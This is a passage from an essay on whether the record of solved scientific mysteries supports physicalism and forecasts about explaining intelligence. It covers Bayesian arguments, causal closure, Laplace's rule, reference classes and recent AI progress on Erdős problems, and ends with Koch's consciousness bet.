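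Motsinger considers both inductions weak, since nobody can rerun the history of science with a control group. They seem about as strong as the argument that present theories are wrong because most past theories were. This comparison weakens the case less than it might seem to, because a series of flawed theories can still explain more and more, which is all the second trend requires. Newton's theory of gravity was wrong in some respects but still explained the tides, and Einstein's theory explains what Newton's did and more.

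### From the success of science to naturalism

Paul Draper, a philosopher of religion, argues that the success of science strongly supports naturalism, the view that there are no supernatural entities. Draper defines a supernatural entity as something that is not part of nature but can affect it, and nature as the physical things in space and time and whatever is reducible to them. A non-physical mind that moved a body would therefore count as supernatural, so Draper's argument is relevant to minds as well as gods.

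Prasetya (2022), in *Methodological Naturalism and Scientific Success*, puts the argument in terms of probability. Let N be naturalism and S the fact that science produces successful explanations. Prasetya takes it as background that scientists look for natural causes and avoid supernatural ones. Bayes's theorem then compares two products. The first, A, is the starting probability of naturalism, P(N), multiplied by P(S | N), the probability of success if naturalism is true. The second, B, is the corresponding product for the view that naturalism is false. In the light of science's success, the probability of naturalism is A's share of the total:

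P(N | S) = A / (A + B)

Draper thinks P(S | N) is high. Most events have causes, and if naturalism is true all of those causes are natural, so people who look for natural causes should do well. P(S | not-N) is lower, because if some causes are supernatural it would be surprising for scientists to explain so much while ignoring them.

Suppose someone starts undecided, with P(N) at 0.5, and gives success a probability of 0.9 if naturalism is true and 0.3 if it is false. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The bottom is 0.45 plus 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.60. Dividing gives 0.75, so the success of science has raised the probability of naturalism from 0.5 to 0.75. Someone who started at 0.1 would reach only 0.25 and would still think naturalism probably false.

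### Survivors of a selection process

Prasetya objects that scientists select their theories for success. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who used it against the claim that scientific theories must be true because they work so well. He argued that the success of current theories is unsurprising because scientists have thrown out the ones that failed, just as mice run from their enemies because species that didn't run have died out.

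Kenneth Boyce imagines a company called Psychics-R-Us. A customer thinks of a three-digit number, and the company produces Clara, who has guessed it correctly. Her guess is unimpressive because the company asked an enormous crowd and picked out someone who got it right. In Prasetya's variation, the company believes that psychics lose their powers when they grow up, so it asks 15,000 minors and turns to adults only if they all fail. There are a thousand possible numbers, so about fifteen of the minors will guess correctly by luck. The company will build an excellent record of finding young "psychics", but this is no evidence that adults lack the power. Similarly, scientists try natural theories first and keep the ones that work, so they could have a good record of natural explanations even in a world with supernatural causes.

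Let Q be the claim that scientists sift a large pool of theories and accept only those that explain something. Prasetya argues that P(S | N and Q) is about equal to P(S | Q), meaning that for someone who already knows about the sifting, learning that naturalism is true hardly raises the probability that science succeeds. In the example above, taking Q into account would raise the likelihood of success without naturalism from 0.3 to perhaps 0.8. The probability of naturalism would then be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, barely above the initial 0.5.

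This works only if the pool already contained a successful natural theory. Psychics-R-Us could rely on chance to produce some winners among its psychics, but scientists have no guarantee that any of their theories will succeed. If lightning really depended on the moods of an angry god, they could sift electrical theories forever without finding one they could use to place a lightning rod. Prasetya fairly says that anyone who treats the argument as a matter of probability must grant that natural theories could succeed in a world with supernatural entities. But that possibility doesn't make their success likely.

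The likelihood is the product of two chances: the chance that a working natural theory exists, and the chance that scientists find it if it does. Sifting raises only the second. If the first chance is 0.4 without naturalism and the second is 0.95, the likelihood is 0.38. With P(S | N) still at 0.9, the probability of naturalism is then about 0.70, much nearer to Draper's result than to Prasetya's.

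Supernatural causes can be orderly, though. Newton at one point suggested that God moves the planets directly. If God moved them exactly according to the law of gravity, astronomers would observe the same things as if nothing lay behind gravity. The success of natural theories is therefore good evidence against erratic supernatural causes but poor evidence against orderly ones. A mental force that followed strict laws would also produce regularities for scientists to discover, but those laws would not be a mechanistic explanation, because they would not show how the mind arises from parts that lack mental powers. In cases such as heredity, scientists did find the parts of a mechanism, and it is hard to see why those parts would have been there if a vital force had been responsible.

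Sifting also does little to explain why theories keep succeeding after scientists have accepted them. If Psychics-R-Us asked its fifteen lucky minors to guess a second number, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that any of them would be right. But astronomers had accepted Newton's theory long before they used it to find Neptune. Richard Boyd similarly objected to van Fraassen that scientists find successful theories too efficiently for selection to be the whole explanation. Prasetya replies that scientists have also accepted many theories that later failed, that they design new theories to keep the successes of old ones, and that modern research is well funded. These points about speed are reasonable, but they don't explain why there were natural theories to find.

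Maarten Boudry and two colleagues add a second piece of evidence, the "miserable track record of supernatural explanations". Prasetya accepts that selection doesn't account for this record, but doubts that it is so miserable. Aristotle's physics, which included an unmoved mover, succeeded for centuries by the standards of its time. Many natural explanations have also been worthless, such as the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

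### When a reason does not carry over

Even a sound forecast that science will explain consciousness might not support physicalism. Zanotti (2022), in *Consciousness, Neuroscience, and Physicalism*, describes an argument in two steps: materialistic science has succeeded so often that it will eventually account for consciousness, and therefore physicalism is true. Critics usually say that the first step begs the question because it assumes that consciousness is like the rest of nature. Zanotti concedes that the argument can avoid this criticism, but argues that the justification for the first step still does not carry over to physicalism.

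Justification transmits when a reason for believing a premise becomes a reason for believing the conclusion. For example, someone whose phone shows that it is −30°C outside may infer that this is the coldest weather they have ever been in. Their reason for trusting the reading is then also a reason for believing this conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives an example of a valid inference that adds no support for its conclusion. Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. An acquaintance sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. Because the twins look the same, the girl's looks justify the belief that she is Jessica only if the acquaintance already has some other reason to rule out Jocelyn, such as knowing that Jocelyn is abroad. That reason already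 supports the belief that the girl is not Jocelyn, so the inference adds nothing. A passport could show that the girl is Jessica without any such help, and the acquaintance could then properly infer that she isn't Jocelyn.

Zanotti's objection makes sense if the record of solved mysteries is like the girl's looks. A dualist who believes that everything except consciousness is physical expects scientists to find physical explanations of lightning, disease and heredity, just as a physicalist does. We therefore can't tell from the history of science which of them is right. To use that history to make a forecast about consciousness, the physicalist needs a separate reason to think that consciousness is not an exception. But that reason already supports physicalism, so the forecast adds no further support.

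The numbers below, which are again only illustrative, test how far this goes.

| View | Starting probability | Likelihood of the record on this view | Probability after the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything is physical | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Everything is physical except consciousness | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Non-physical causes are common | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The record raises the probability of physicalism from 0.40 to 0.62, so it provides some support. But physicalism is still twice as probable as the second view, just as it was before. The gain comes entirely at the expense of the third view, that non-physical causes are common, which was once widespread but has few defenders among philosophers today. Zanotti's objection therefore works in the dispute between physicalists and dualists who make an exception only of consciousness, but it would not work as a claim that the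 record provides no support at all.

Philosophers also disagree about transmission failure itself. In *Transmission Failure Failure*, Silins (2005) argues that the standard view of the supposed examples is false, partly because its defenders confuse having a justification for a belief with basing the belief on it. Most of the debate concerns deductive arguments, whereas the physicalist's first step is inductive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, a good inductive argument transmits part of the justification for its premises. The table does not depend on this debate, because it uses only Bayes's theorem.

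The track-record argument doesn't need the step from forecast to physicalism, since its first conclusion is itself a forecast. But its advocates face a similar demand for evidence about intelligence or the brain, in addition to a list of other things scientists have explained. Someone who thinks intelligence is the one exception to mechanism would also have expected scientists to explain lightning and disease, so the list alone doesn't answer that person.

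### Promissory materialism

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that materialists had no such evidence. *The New Promissory Materialism*, a section of the 1977 book that Popper wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, describes philosophers who accept that materialism is not tenable now but promise that it will eventually win. They predict that as brain research progresses, people will talk less about thoughts and more about brain processes, until the mind seems as outdated as witches.

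Popper calls this prophecy "baseless". Its supporters had not tried to base it on a survey of brain research, and they ignored researchers such as the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who started out identifying the mind with the brain and ended up a dualist. Popper adds that people cannot abolish cats or elephants by no longer talking about them. He imagines a physicalist replying that scientists have often corrected well-tested beliefs, so they might one day correct the belief in subjective experience. Popper answers that the physicalist offers only "a cheque drawn against his future prospects". In his view, past corrections show only that all knowledge is fallible, which is no more a reason to doubt experience than to doubt elephants.

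Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the track-record argument, which predicts that scientists will explain intelligence, not that people will stop talking about it. People still talk about heat even though physicists have explained it. The image of the cheque also suggests a reply. A bank deciding whether to lend gives more weight to a long history of repaid loans than to a promise, and someone who cites heredity and infectious disease is offering a history of this kind. But a customer who has repaid a dozen car loans might still be unable to repay a much larger loan, and intelligence might similarly be much harder to explain than heredity or infectious disease.

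A history of successes in brain research would be more persuasive, and it would provide the survey that Popper said was missing. The philosopher John Bickle, whose work Motsinger discusses, predicts that psychology will reduce to neuroscience because some of it already has. Bickle's main example is the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied, in which a dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the sound. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for how much the association grows on each trial:

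ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in the strength of the association, λ is the strength of the food as a stimulus, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals for food that are present. Motsinger sets αβ to 0.5 and λ to 1. The bell's association then grows by 0.5 on the first trial and 0.25 on the second, and it approaches 1 as the trials continue. Suppose the bell has reached 0.99 and an experimenter starts flashing a light with it. The light gains only 0.5 × (1 − 0.99), or 0.005. The dog learns almost nothing about the light because it already expects food when it hears the bell. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and experiments have confirmed it.

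Bickle argues that a process in nerve cells called long-term potentiation explains this kind of learning. When two connected cells repeatedly fire close together in time, the connection between them gets stronger. If one cell responds to the bell and another to the food, the bell alone will eventually set off the food cell. This explains gradual learning, but it doesn't explain blocking on its own, because the cells for the light and the food also fire together. Something must register that the food was expected. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found dopamine cells in monkeys that could plausibly do this. The cells fire strongly at an unexpected drop of juice and hardly at all when a signal has predicted it.

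Motsinger still considers Bickle's forecast weak by the standards of a scientific experiment, and prefers to treat each reduction as part of a case for physicalism that can be made now. Even so, the forecast is better supported than a promise, because it starts from mechanisms that researchers have found in brains. These mechanisms explain a small part of what an intelligent animal does, such as learning to expect food, which is much simpler than planning a journey or proving a theorem.

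### No room for another cause

David Papineau's argument for physicalism starts from what scientists have discovered about the causes of physical events and does not depend on how many mysteries they have solved. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Naturalism* (2007), sets out the relevant history.

The mechanical philosophy made it hard to see how a non-physical mind could move a body, since such a mind cannot collide with anything. Descartes believed that collisions preserve the total amount of motion, meaning mass times speed, but not its direction. He therefore thought the mind could steer particles in the pineal gland, a small structure in the brain, without changing their speed. Physicists ruled this out when they recognised that momentum, which includes direction, is conserved. By then, however, Newton's physics had made room for mental forces, as it had for vital ones.

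In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists concluded that the total of kinetic and potential energy never changes. A special mental force was still possible, but it had to store energy and release it according to strict laws. It could not arise spontaneously, because then nothing would stop it from creating extra energy.

Twentieth-century physiologists who looked inside nerve cells found no effects that required forces other than those that also act outside living bodies. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed that a nerve impulse in a squid consists of sodium and potassium ions flowing across the cell's membrane, and they calculated its shape and speed from measurements of those flows. According to Papineau in *The Problem of Consciousness*, this detailed knowledge of neurons left mental forces without a place in science. Most scientists and philosophers came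 to accept the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every physical effect has a fully physical cause.

Papineau's argument then runs as follows:

1. Mental causes have physical effects. Wanting a taxi, for example, makes people wave their arms.
2. Every physical effect has a fully physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental causes do not regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
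4. So mental causes are not separate from physical ones.

The third premise denies that every wave of an arm has two separate causes, each sufficient on its own, as a death does when two bullets hit the heart at once. Quantum mechanics doesn't help the dualist much. If physics fixes only the probabilities of some events, a separate mental cause would have to change those probabilities, which the physical circumstances have already fixed. The conclusion doesn't require each type of thought to be a particular type of brain state. Two people might both think about the square root of two while different things happen in their brains, as long as neither thought requires anything beyond the physical facts.

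This argument is better than counting successes because its evidence comes from the brain. A list of solved mysteries supports a conclusion about intelligence only if intelligence resembles the things on the list, but measurements of the currents in a nerve cell do not depend on that resemblance. The argument also avoids much of the worry that people remember the solved mysteries and forget the others. And it provides evidence against the view that the mind is the one exception, which the record of past successes could not do. A non-physical mind that moved the body would have to affect matter somewhere, most plausibly in the nervous system, where physiologists have been looking.

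With the earlier numbers, physicalism was twice as probable as the exception, and the list of solved mysteries did not change that ratio. Suppose that the physiologists' findings have a probability of 0.9 if everything is physical and 0.3 if a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Those findings would make physicalism six times as probable as the exception.

### How secure closure is

Hempel's dilemma also applies to closure, because the principle relies on the word "physical". Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, responds by defining physics as whatever science turns out to be needed to fully explain ordinary physical effects, such as stones falling and the matter in our arms moving. Physics is then complete by definition, which proves nothing about the mind. The substantial claim is that this science will not need mental categories. Papineau expects physicists to add to their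 present categories of energy, fields and spacetime, but not to add beliefs or desires. If they did need to, he says, there would be plenty of events inside people's heads that current physics can't explain, and physicists would not have to build expensive particle accelerators to find such events.

This is still an inductive claim, and its strength depends on how closely anyone has looked. The philosopher Barbara Montero compares it with disbelief in ghosts. The lack of evidence for ghosts counts against them only if we have a fairly good idea of what causes the noises people blame on them. Physiologists know in detail how single neurons signal to one another, but much less about how billions of neurons together produce a decision. In 2019 the neuroscientist Christof Koch admitted that there was still no complete working model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only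 302 nerve cells. A dualist could therefore suggest that mental forces appear only in large and complicated networks. No observation so far rules this out, but such forces would have to act on ions and molecules, and no experiment has given any sign of them.

The physicist George Ellis objects to the stronger claim that the lowest level of physics determines everything the brain does. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), he argues that higher levels of organisation have real causal powers, and that causal closure holds only across all the levels together, including social ones. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has defended the opposite view in a dialogue with him. A standard example shows the appeal of higher-level causes. If a pigeon pecks at tiles of any shade of red, it is more accurate to say that a tile's redness caused the peck than that its being crimson did. Similarly, it may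 be more accurate to say that a person's desire for a taxi moved their arm than to name the exact state of their neurons. Higher-level causes matter for how scientists should explain the brain, but they don't refute mechanism, because a mechanistic explanation already describes how the parts are organised as well as the parts themselves.

A dualist can also reject the first premise and say that conscious experience is a by-product of the brain that has no physical effects. Nothing in physiology refutes this, which is one reason to treat consciousness separately. But the same reply doesn't work for intelligence in the sense of prediction and steering, because an intelligent being has physical effects when it wins chess games or builds reactors.

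Causal closure provides strong evidence that intelligence has physical causes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them. Papineau notes that his argument requires only that physical causes determine what happens, not that they help people understand it. To explain a chess player's skill, scientists would have to find the parts and the organisation that matter among billions of cells. The record of past searches like this is still the main evidence of whether they are likely to succeed.

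## From "eventually" to a probability and a date

Estimating a probability from past searches requires counting the failures as well as the successes. Tim Minchin's line about mysteries, which Muehlhauser quotes in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, covers only "every mystery ever solved". It would be just as true if half of all the mysteries people worked on had never been solved, because it leaves those out.

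This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by gathering cases in a way that favours one outcome. Memory makes it worse. Writers retell the story of Kelvin and the vitalists because an eminent person was wrong. A physiologist who said in 1900 that the purpose of sleep would still be unclear a century later was right, but nobody puts that in a list of famous predictions.

Announcements about AI in mathematics have recently had the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Even with a denominator, the count can mislead. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used AI to go through 700 conjectures listed as open in an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős,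 and had answers to 13. But 13/700 is not the rate at which the AI solved open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), only four of the solutions were new, and the other nine were old ones that people had forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

The usual remedy is a random sample. The philosopher of science John Norton (2026), in *Applications of small-e empiricism*, describes how Moti Mizrahi tried this on scientific theories. Philosophers who expect present theories to fail cite lists of discarded ones, such as phlogiston and the vital force, and these lists have the opposite bias to Minchin's. Mizrahi compiled an inventory of past science and picked forty theories and forty laws from it at random. Scientists had abandoned only six of the theories and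 five of the laws. Mysteries would be harder to sample this way, because a question on which nobody makes progress often leaves little trace in the literature.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for predicting the next trial from a run of past ones. If s of n trials succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is

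(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first trial. After s successes in n trials, each value of p gets a weight proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), and the average of p under those weights is the rule's formula. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of successes never produces certainty.

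Ten solved mysteries out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. Adding five open mysteries and counting them as failures gives 11/17, or about 65%. Neither figure is satisfactory, because the first ignores the open cases and the second treats them as if nobody will ever solve them. In 1850 the second method would have counted infectious disease, heredity and the Sun's energy as failures.

Medical researchers face this difficulty when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses the fact that each of those patients survived for at least a certain time. Suppose scientists solved three mysteries after 20, 50 and 100 years, while two others have been open for 30 and 150 years. At 20 years, four of the five are still unsolved, a fraction of 0.8. The mystery that is only 30 years old then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will still be unsolved at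 later ages. At 50 years, two of the remaining three are still unsolved, so the fraction falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. At 100 years, one of the remaining two is still unsolved, so the fraction halves to 0.27.

On this estimate, about 27% of such mysteries stay open for more than a century. Leaving out the open cases would give 0%, and counting them as failures would give 40%. The estimator is better than either, but it assumes that mysteries that drop out have the same prospects as others of the same age. It also can't distinguish a mystery that will take a thousand years from one that nobody will ever solve.

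The probability depends on what counts as one mystery, and no method of estimation can settle that. Of the thirteen old mysteries in the earlier table, ten left something to explain and are no longer open. Eight of those ten received a mechanistic explanation, so Laplace's rule gives 9/12, or 75%. But the table treats infectious disease as a single mystery. If it listed twenty diseases separately, there would be 27 successes in 29 cases, and the rule would give 28/31, or 90%, for the same history. The twenty diseases are not really independent trials, because once Robert Koch had shown how to grow bacteria in pure cultures, other researchers used the same method to find the causes of one disease after another.

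### Three classes for intelligence

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes how the probability of a proposition can change depending on how one classifies it. For example, smokers and marathon runners have different life expectancies, so an estimate for a forty-year-old who is both depends on which class one uses. Intelligence fits into at least three classes.

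| Class | Other members | How the searches have gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological functions | Digestion, the circulation of the blood, muscle contraction | Physiologists have good mechanistic explanations of most of them. |
| Conscious phenomena | Pain, dreaming, the look of red | Scientists know many of the brain events that accompany them but agree on no explanation. |
| Large engineering goals | Powered flight, landing on the Moon, power stations that run on nuclear fusion | Engineers achieved the first two. They have worked on fusion since the 1950s. |

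This problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, and Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations, including the view that a probability is somebody's degree of belief. A person who holds that view still has to decide which of the three classes should guide their belief about intelligence.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer, for example, can compare its predictions with what happens to a million drivers and adjust the classes that work badly. Nobody can do this for intelligence, because people will explain it at most once.

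Some of the disagreement disappears when a forecaster specifies the conclusion. Biological functions are the natural class for the conclusion that scientists will explain natural intelligence, because intelligence here means the performance of tasks. Engineering goals are more relevant to the conclusion that machines will match and exceed people, and conscious phenomena are most relevant to questions about experience. But even the right class may contain no close match. The heart, for example, has one main job, whereas the brain has tens of billions of neurons and performs an enormous variety of tasks.

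### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003) thinks there is no general rule for when to extend a pattern to new cases. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, he compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The inferences have the same form, but the first is so reliable that chemists need only a few samples, and the second is poor. The difference comes from facts about the materials. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

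According to Norton's material theory of induction, every good induction depends on background facts of this kind. Norton summarizes this as "All induction is local." A forecaster who wants to extend the record of solved mysteries to intelligence therefore needs a fact that makes mysteries alike in the way that samples of bismuth are alike.

Solved mysteries look more like wax, because lightning, tuberculosis and heredity have little in common physically. They are on the same list because people once failed to understand them, and Yudkowsky and Churchland both insist that this is a fact about people. If mysteriousness is not a property of the phenomena, it gives no reason to expect them to turn out alike, and the induction is weaker.

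Norton's 2026 book discusses Elay Shech's search for background facts that would justify predicting the fate of present theories from the failure of past ones. Shech found that scientists, their methods and their kinds of explanation varied too much to justify this. Shech was examining the pessimistic argument that present theories will fail, but the same variety is a problem for optimists who infer from Franklin's success with lightning that the brain will be explained too.

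An advocate could reply that the record supports a more useful generalisation, that complicated things owe their abilities to simpler parts. This is a better argument, although it then depends largely on brain research. Norton also relies on a track record, citing the "extensive record of success of empiricism" in support of learning from experience. But he explains that experience succeeds because light, sound and other physical processes connect observers with what they study, and a record is much more persuasive when someone can explain what produced it.

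The material theory also casts doubt on the starting point of Laplace's rule. With no trials, the rule gives any mystery a 1/2 chance of being solved. Norton warns against turning ignorance into a probability in this way. Suppose we have no evidence about which of a hundred outcomes will occur. Someone who spreads the probability evenly will be 99% confident that one of the first ninety-nine will occur, without having learned anything to justify that confidence.

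Not everyone accepts that inductions need local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton's theory but grants that the natural way to attack it is to find a reasonable induction that doesn't rely on such facts. Thomas Kelly suggested this approach, and Richard Dawid later tried to carry it out. For example, someone who presses the button on an unfamiliar device a hundred times, and sees it light up each time, will expect it to light up again. Norton could answer that they already know a lot about devices and buttons. Critics and defenders could still agree that an induction from phenomena as different as lightning and heredity needs more support than one from identical button presses.

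### "Eventually" and "soon"

A simple model shows how far apart "eventually" and "soon" can be. Suppose that a mystery has the same chance of being solved in every year that it remains open. Its half-life, h, is the time by which the chance of a solution reaches one half. The probability of a solution within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 100 years, a solution is 97% likely within 500 years and 99.9% likely within 1,000, but only about 13% likely within the next 20.

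| Half-life | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 43% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 13% | 50% | 97% |
| 400 years | 3% | 16% | 58% |

Two people could therefore agree that scientists will almost certainly explain intelligence and still disagree completely about whether anyone alive today will see it.

The near certainty of a solution in the long run is an assumption of the model, not a finding. Suppose instead that one mystery in five is insoluble and the rest have a half-life of 100 years. After 300 years, one-eighth of the soluble mysteries are still unsolved. They make up 10% of the original total and the insoluble ones make up 20%, so a mystery still open at that age is twice as likely to be insoluble as soluble. In the constant-rate model, by contrast, its chance of being solved in the next 20 years is still 13%, however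 long people have worked on it.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics provides some of the best data on such waits, because mathematicians usually agree about whether a conjecture has been settled. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Asya Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that a constant rate of resolution fits the data closely, with a half-life of 117 years. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts open conjectures as waits that have not yet ended. At this rate, an open conjecture has about an 11% chance of being settled within 20 years.

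Bergal warns that the sample consists of conjectures that people remember. They may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short, but they may also be more likely to remember the hardest ones, which would make it too long. Few of the conjectures are old enough to provide much evidence about the later centuries of the curve.

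AI has changed this rate in at least some parts of mathematics. The best evidence comes from lists that somebody drew up before the solutions arrived. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, published his "Top 10 Erdős Problems", partly to show that the problems were not all trivial. One of them was the unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved it. Bloom recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not a month later. With a half-life of 117 years, the chance that any of ten conjectures would fall within those 34 days is about 1 in 180. (This slightly overstates the case, because people would have paid less attention to the list if nothing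 on it had fallen.)

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Five AI models attempted each one, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%), and the other models settled none. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would settle only about 0.4 of these conjectures a year, so two would take them about five years. There is little reason to expect two more from every repetition of the test, because the model presumably solved the ones that were easiest for it.

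The totals in the Erdős database are less helpful, because they do not show on their own whether the pace rose. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. By early August 2026 there were 652 out of 1,217, so the number of open problems had fallen by 33 while the list had grown by 112. If all the new entries were already solved when Bloom added them, 33 problems changed status. If all of them were open, 145 changed. Over nine months, that is between 4 and 16 a month, a range that includes the earlier rate. Some of the changes also record the rediscovery of old proofs.

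*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed 32,944 mathematics papers and found that the share reporting a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% in August. The papers reporting such contributions dealt with 717 named open problems and described 510 of them as fully resolved. This is not a success rate, because people rarely write papers about failed attempts. Most of the problems the survey could date were also fairly new, with only 92 of 329 from before 2000. But AI has settled old and famous problems too. In July it produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra's results on ten open problems in August, all with computer-checked proofs.

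So a rate that has held for centuries can change within a year when a new tool arrives. The same thing happened with infectious disease. Two centuries passed between the first observation of bacteria and Robert Koch's work on anthrax, but within another thirty years researchers had found the causes of cholera, diphtheria, plague and syphilis. A forecast made in 1870 that assumed a constant rate would have put these discoveries far too late.

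It is harder to say how much AI will speed up the explanation of intelligence. Erdős problems suit language models unusually well, partly because most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models have been most successful. A computer can also check any mathematical proof written in a suitable language. But an explanation of the brain has to agree with experiments on living tissue, which take time however quickly someone thinks of the explanation. Forecasts of when machines will match people rely mainly on the record of the machines' own progress.

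### Koch's wager

The neuroscientist Christof Koch bet on a date for solving the mystery of consciousness and lost. In the early 1990s, he and Francis Crick argued that consciousness was ready for scientific explanation. According to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, they reasoned that just as Crick and Watson had solved heredity by finding the structure of DNA, scientists would solve consciousness by finding its basis in the brain. Their candidate was groups of brain cells that fire together about 40 times a second. The philosopher David Chalmers doubted that this or any other physical process could explain why perception comes with experience.

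In 1998, Koch offered Chalmers a bet in a bar in Bremen. According to The Debrief, he staked a case of fine wine that someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Finding the neural correlates to consciousness is still a good bet* explains that the wager concerned neural correlates, the patterns of brain activity that underlie conscious experiences. Koch could have won without answering Chalmers's deeper question.

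Koch and Chalmers settled the bet on stage at New York University in June 2023. By then, researchers had replaced the 40-hertz hypothesis with many rival theories that disagreed even about which parts of the brain matter. The terms required the evidence to be "clear", and Chalmers said, "It's clear that things are not clear." Koch agreed and handed over the wine. He then offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted.

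Koch's loss is weak evidence that the question will never be answered. With a half-life of 100 years, he had only a 16% chance of winning. His loss would have been surprising only if the half-life were very short. With a half-life of ten years, for instance, there was an 18% chance that the question would still be open in 2023. The loss therefore counts against the optimism of the 1990s, but it barely helps distinguish a mystery that will take a century to solve from one that will never be solved.

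On the evening of the concession, researchers also presented early results from a test of two leading theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, known as Cogitate, which Koch and Chalmers co-authored. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams ran the experiments.

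The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers used brain scanners for most of them and electrodes inside the skull for 34 patients with epilepsy. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred, but the second was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object, but the researchers found no sign there of which particular face or object it was.

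Each theory passed some of its tests. For example, activity at the back of the cortex reflected how long a picture was shown, as integrated information theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner, and acknowledged that supporters could change their claims about where consciousness occurs in the brain while keeping the mathematical core of their theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, argues that the more important lesson is how limited the measurements were. Electrodes inside the skull, for instance, covered very little of the early visual areas where one of the crucial predictions applied.

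Researchers are now extending the tests to animals, in which they can record from individual neurons much more freely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Koch is a co-author, and he has until 2048 to win his second bet.

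## The hard problem of consciousness

Koch's second bet, like his first, is about which brain activity accompanies conscious experience. Winning it would not explain why that activity comes with any experience at all. Some philosophers think this question is so unlike those about lightning, disease and heredity that the history of solved mysteries gives no reason to expect an answer.

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel objected to the way materialist philosophers of the time compared the relation between mind and brain to famous scientific successes. He listed five of their examples, including lightning and electrical discharge, the gene and DNA, and water and H2O. He thought it very unlikely that any of these unrelated successes would shed light on the mind, and suspected that philosophers used them out of a general human weakness for explaining the incomprehensible in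 familiar terms.

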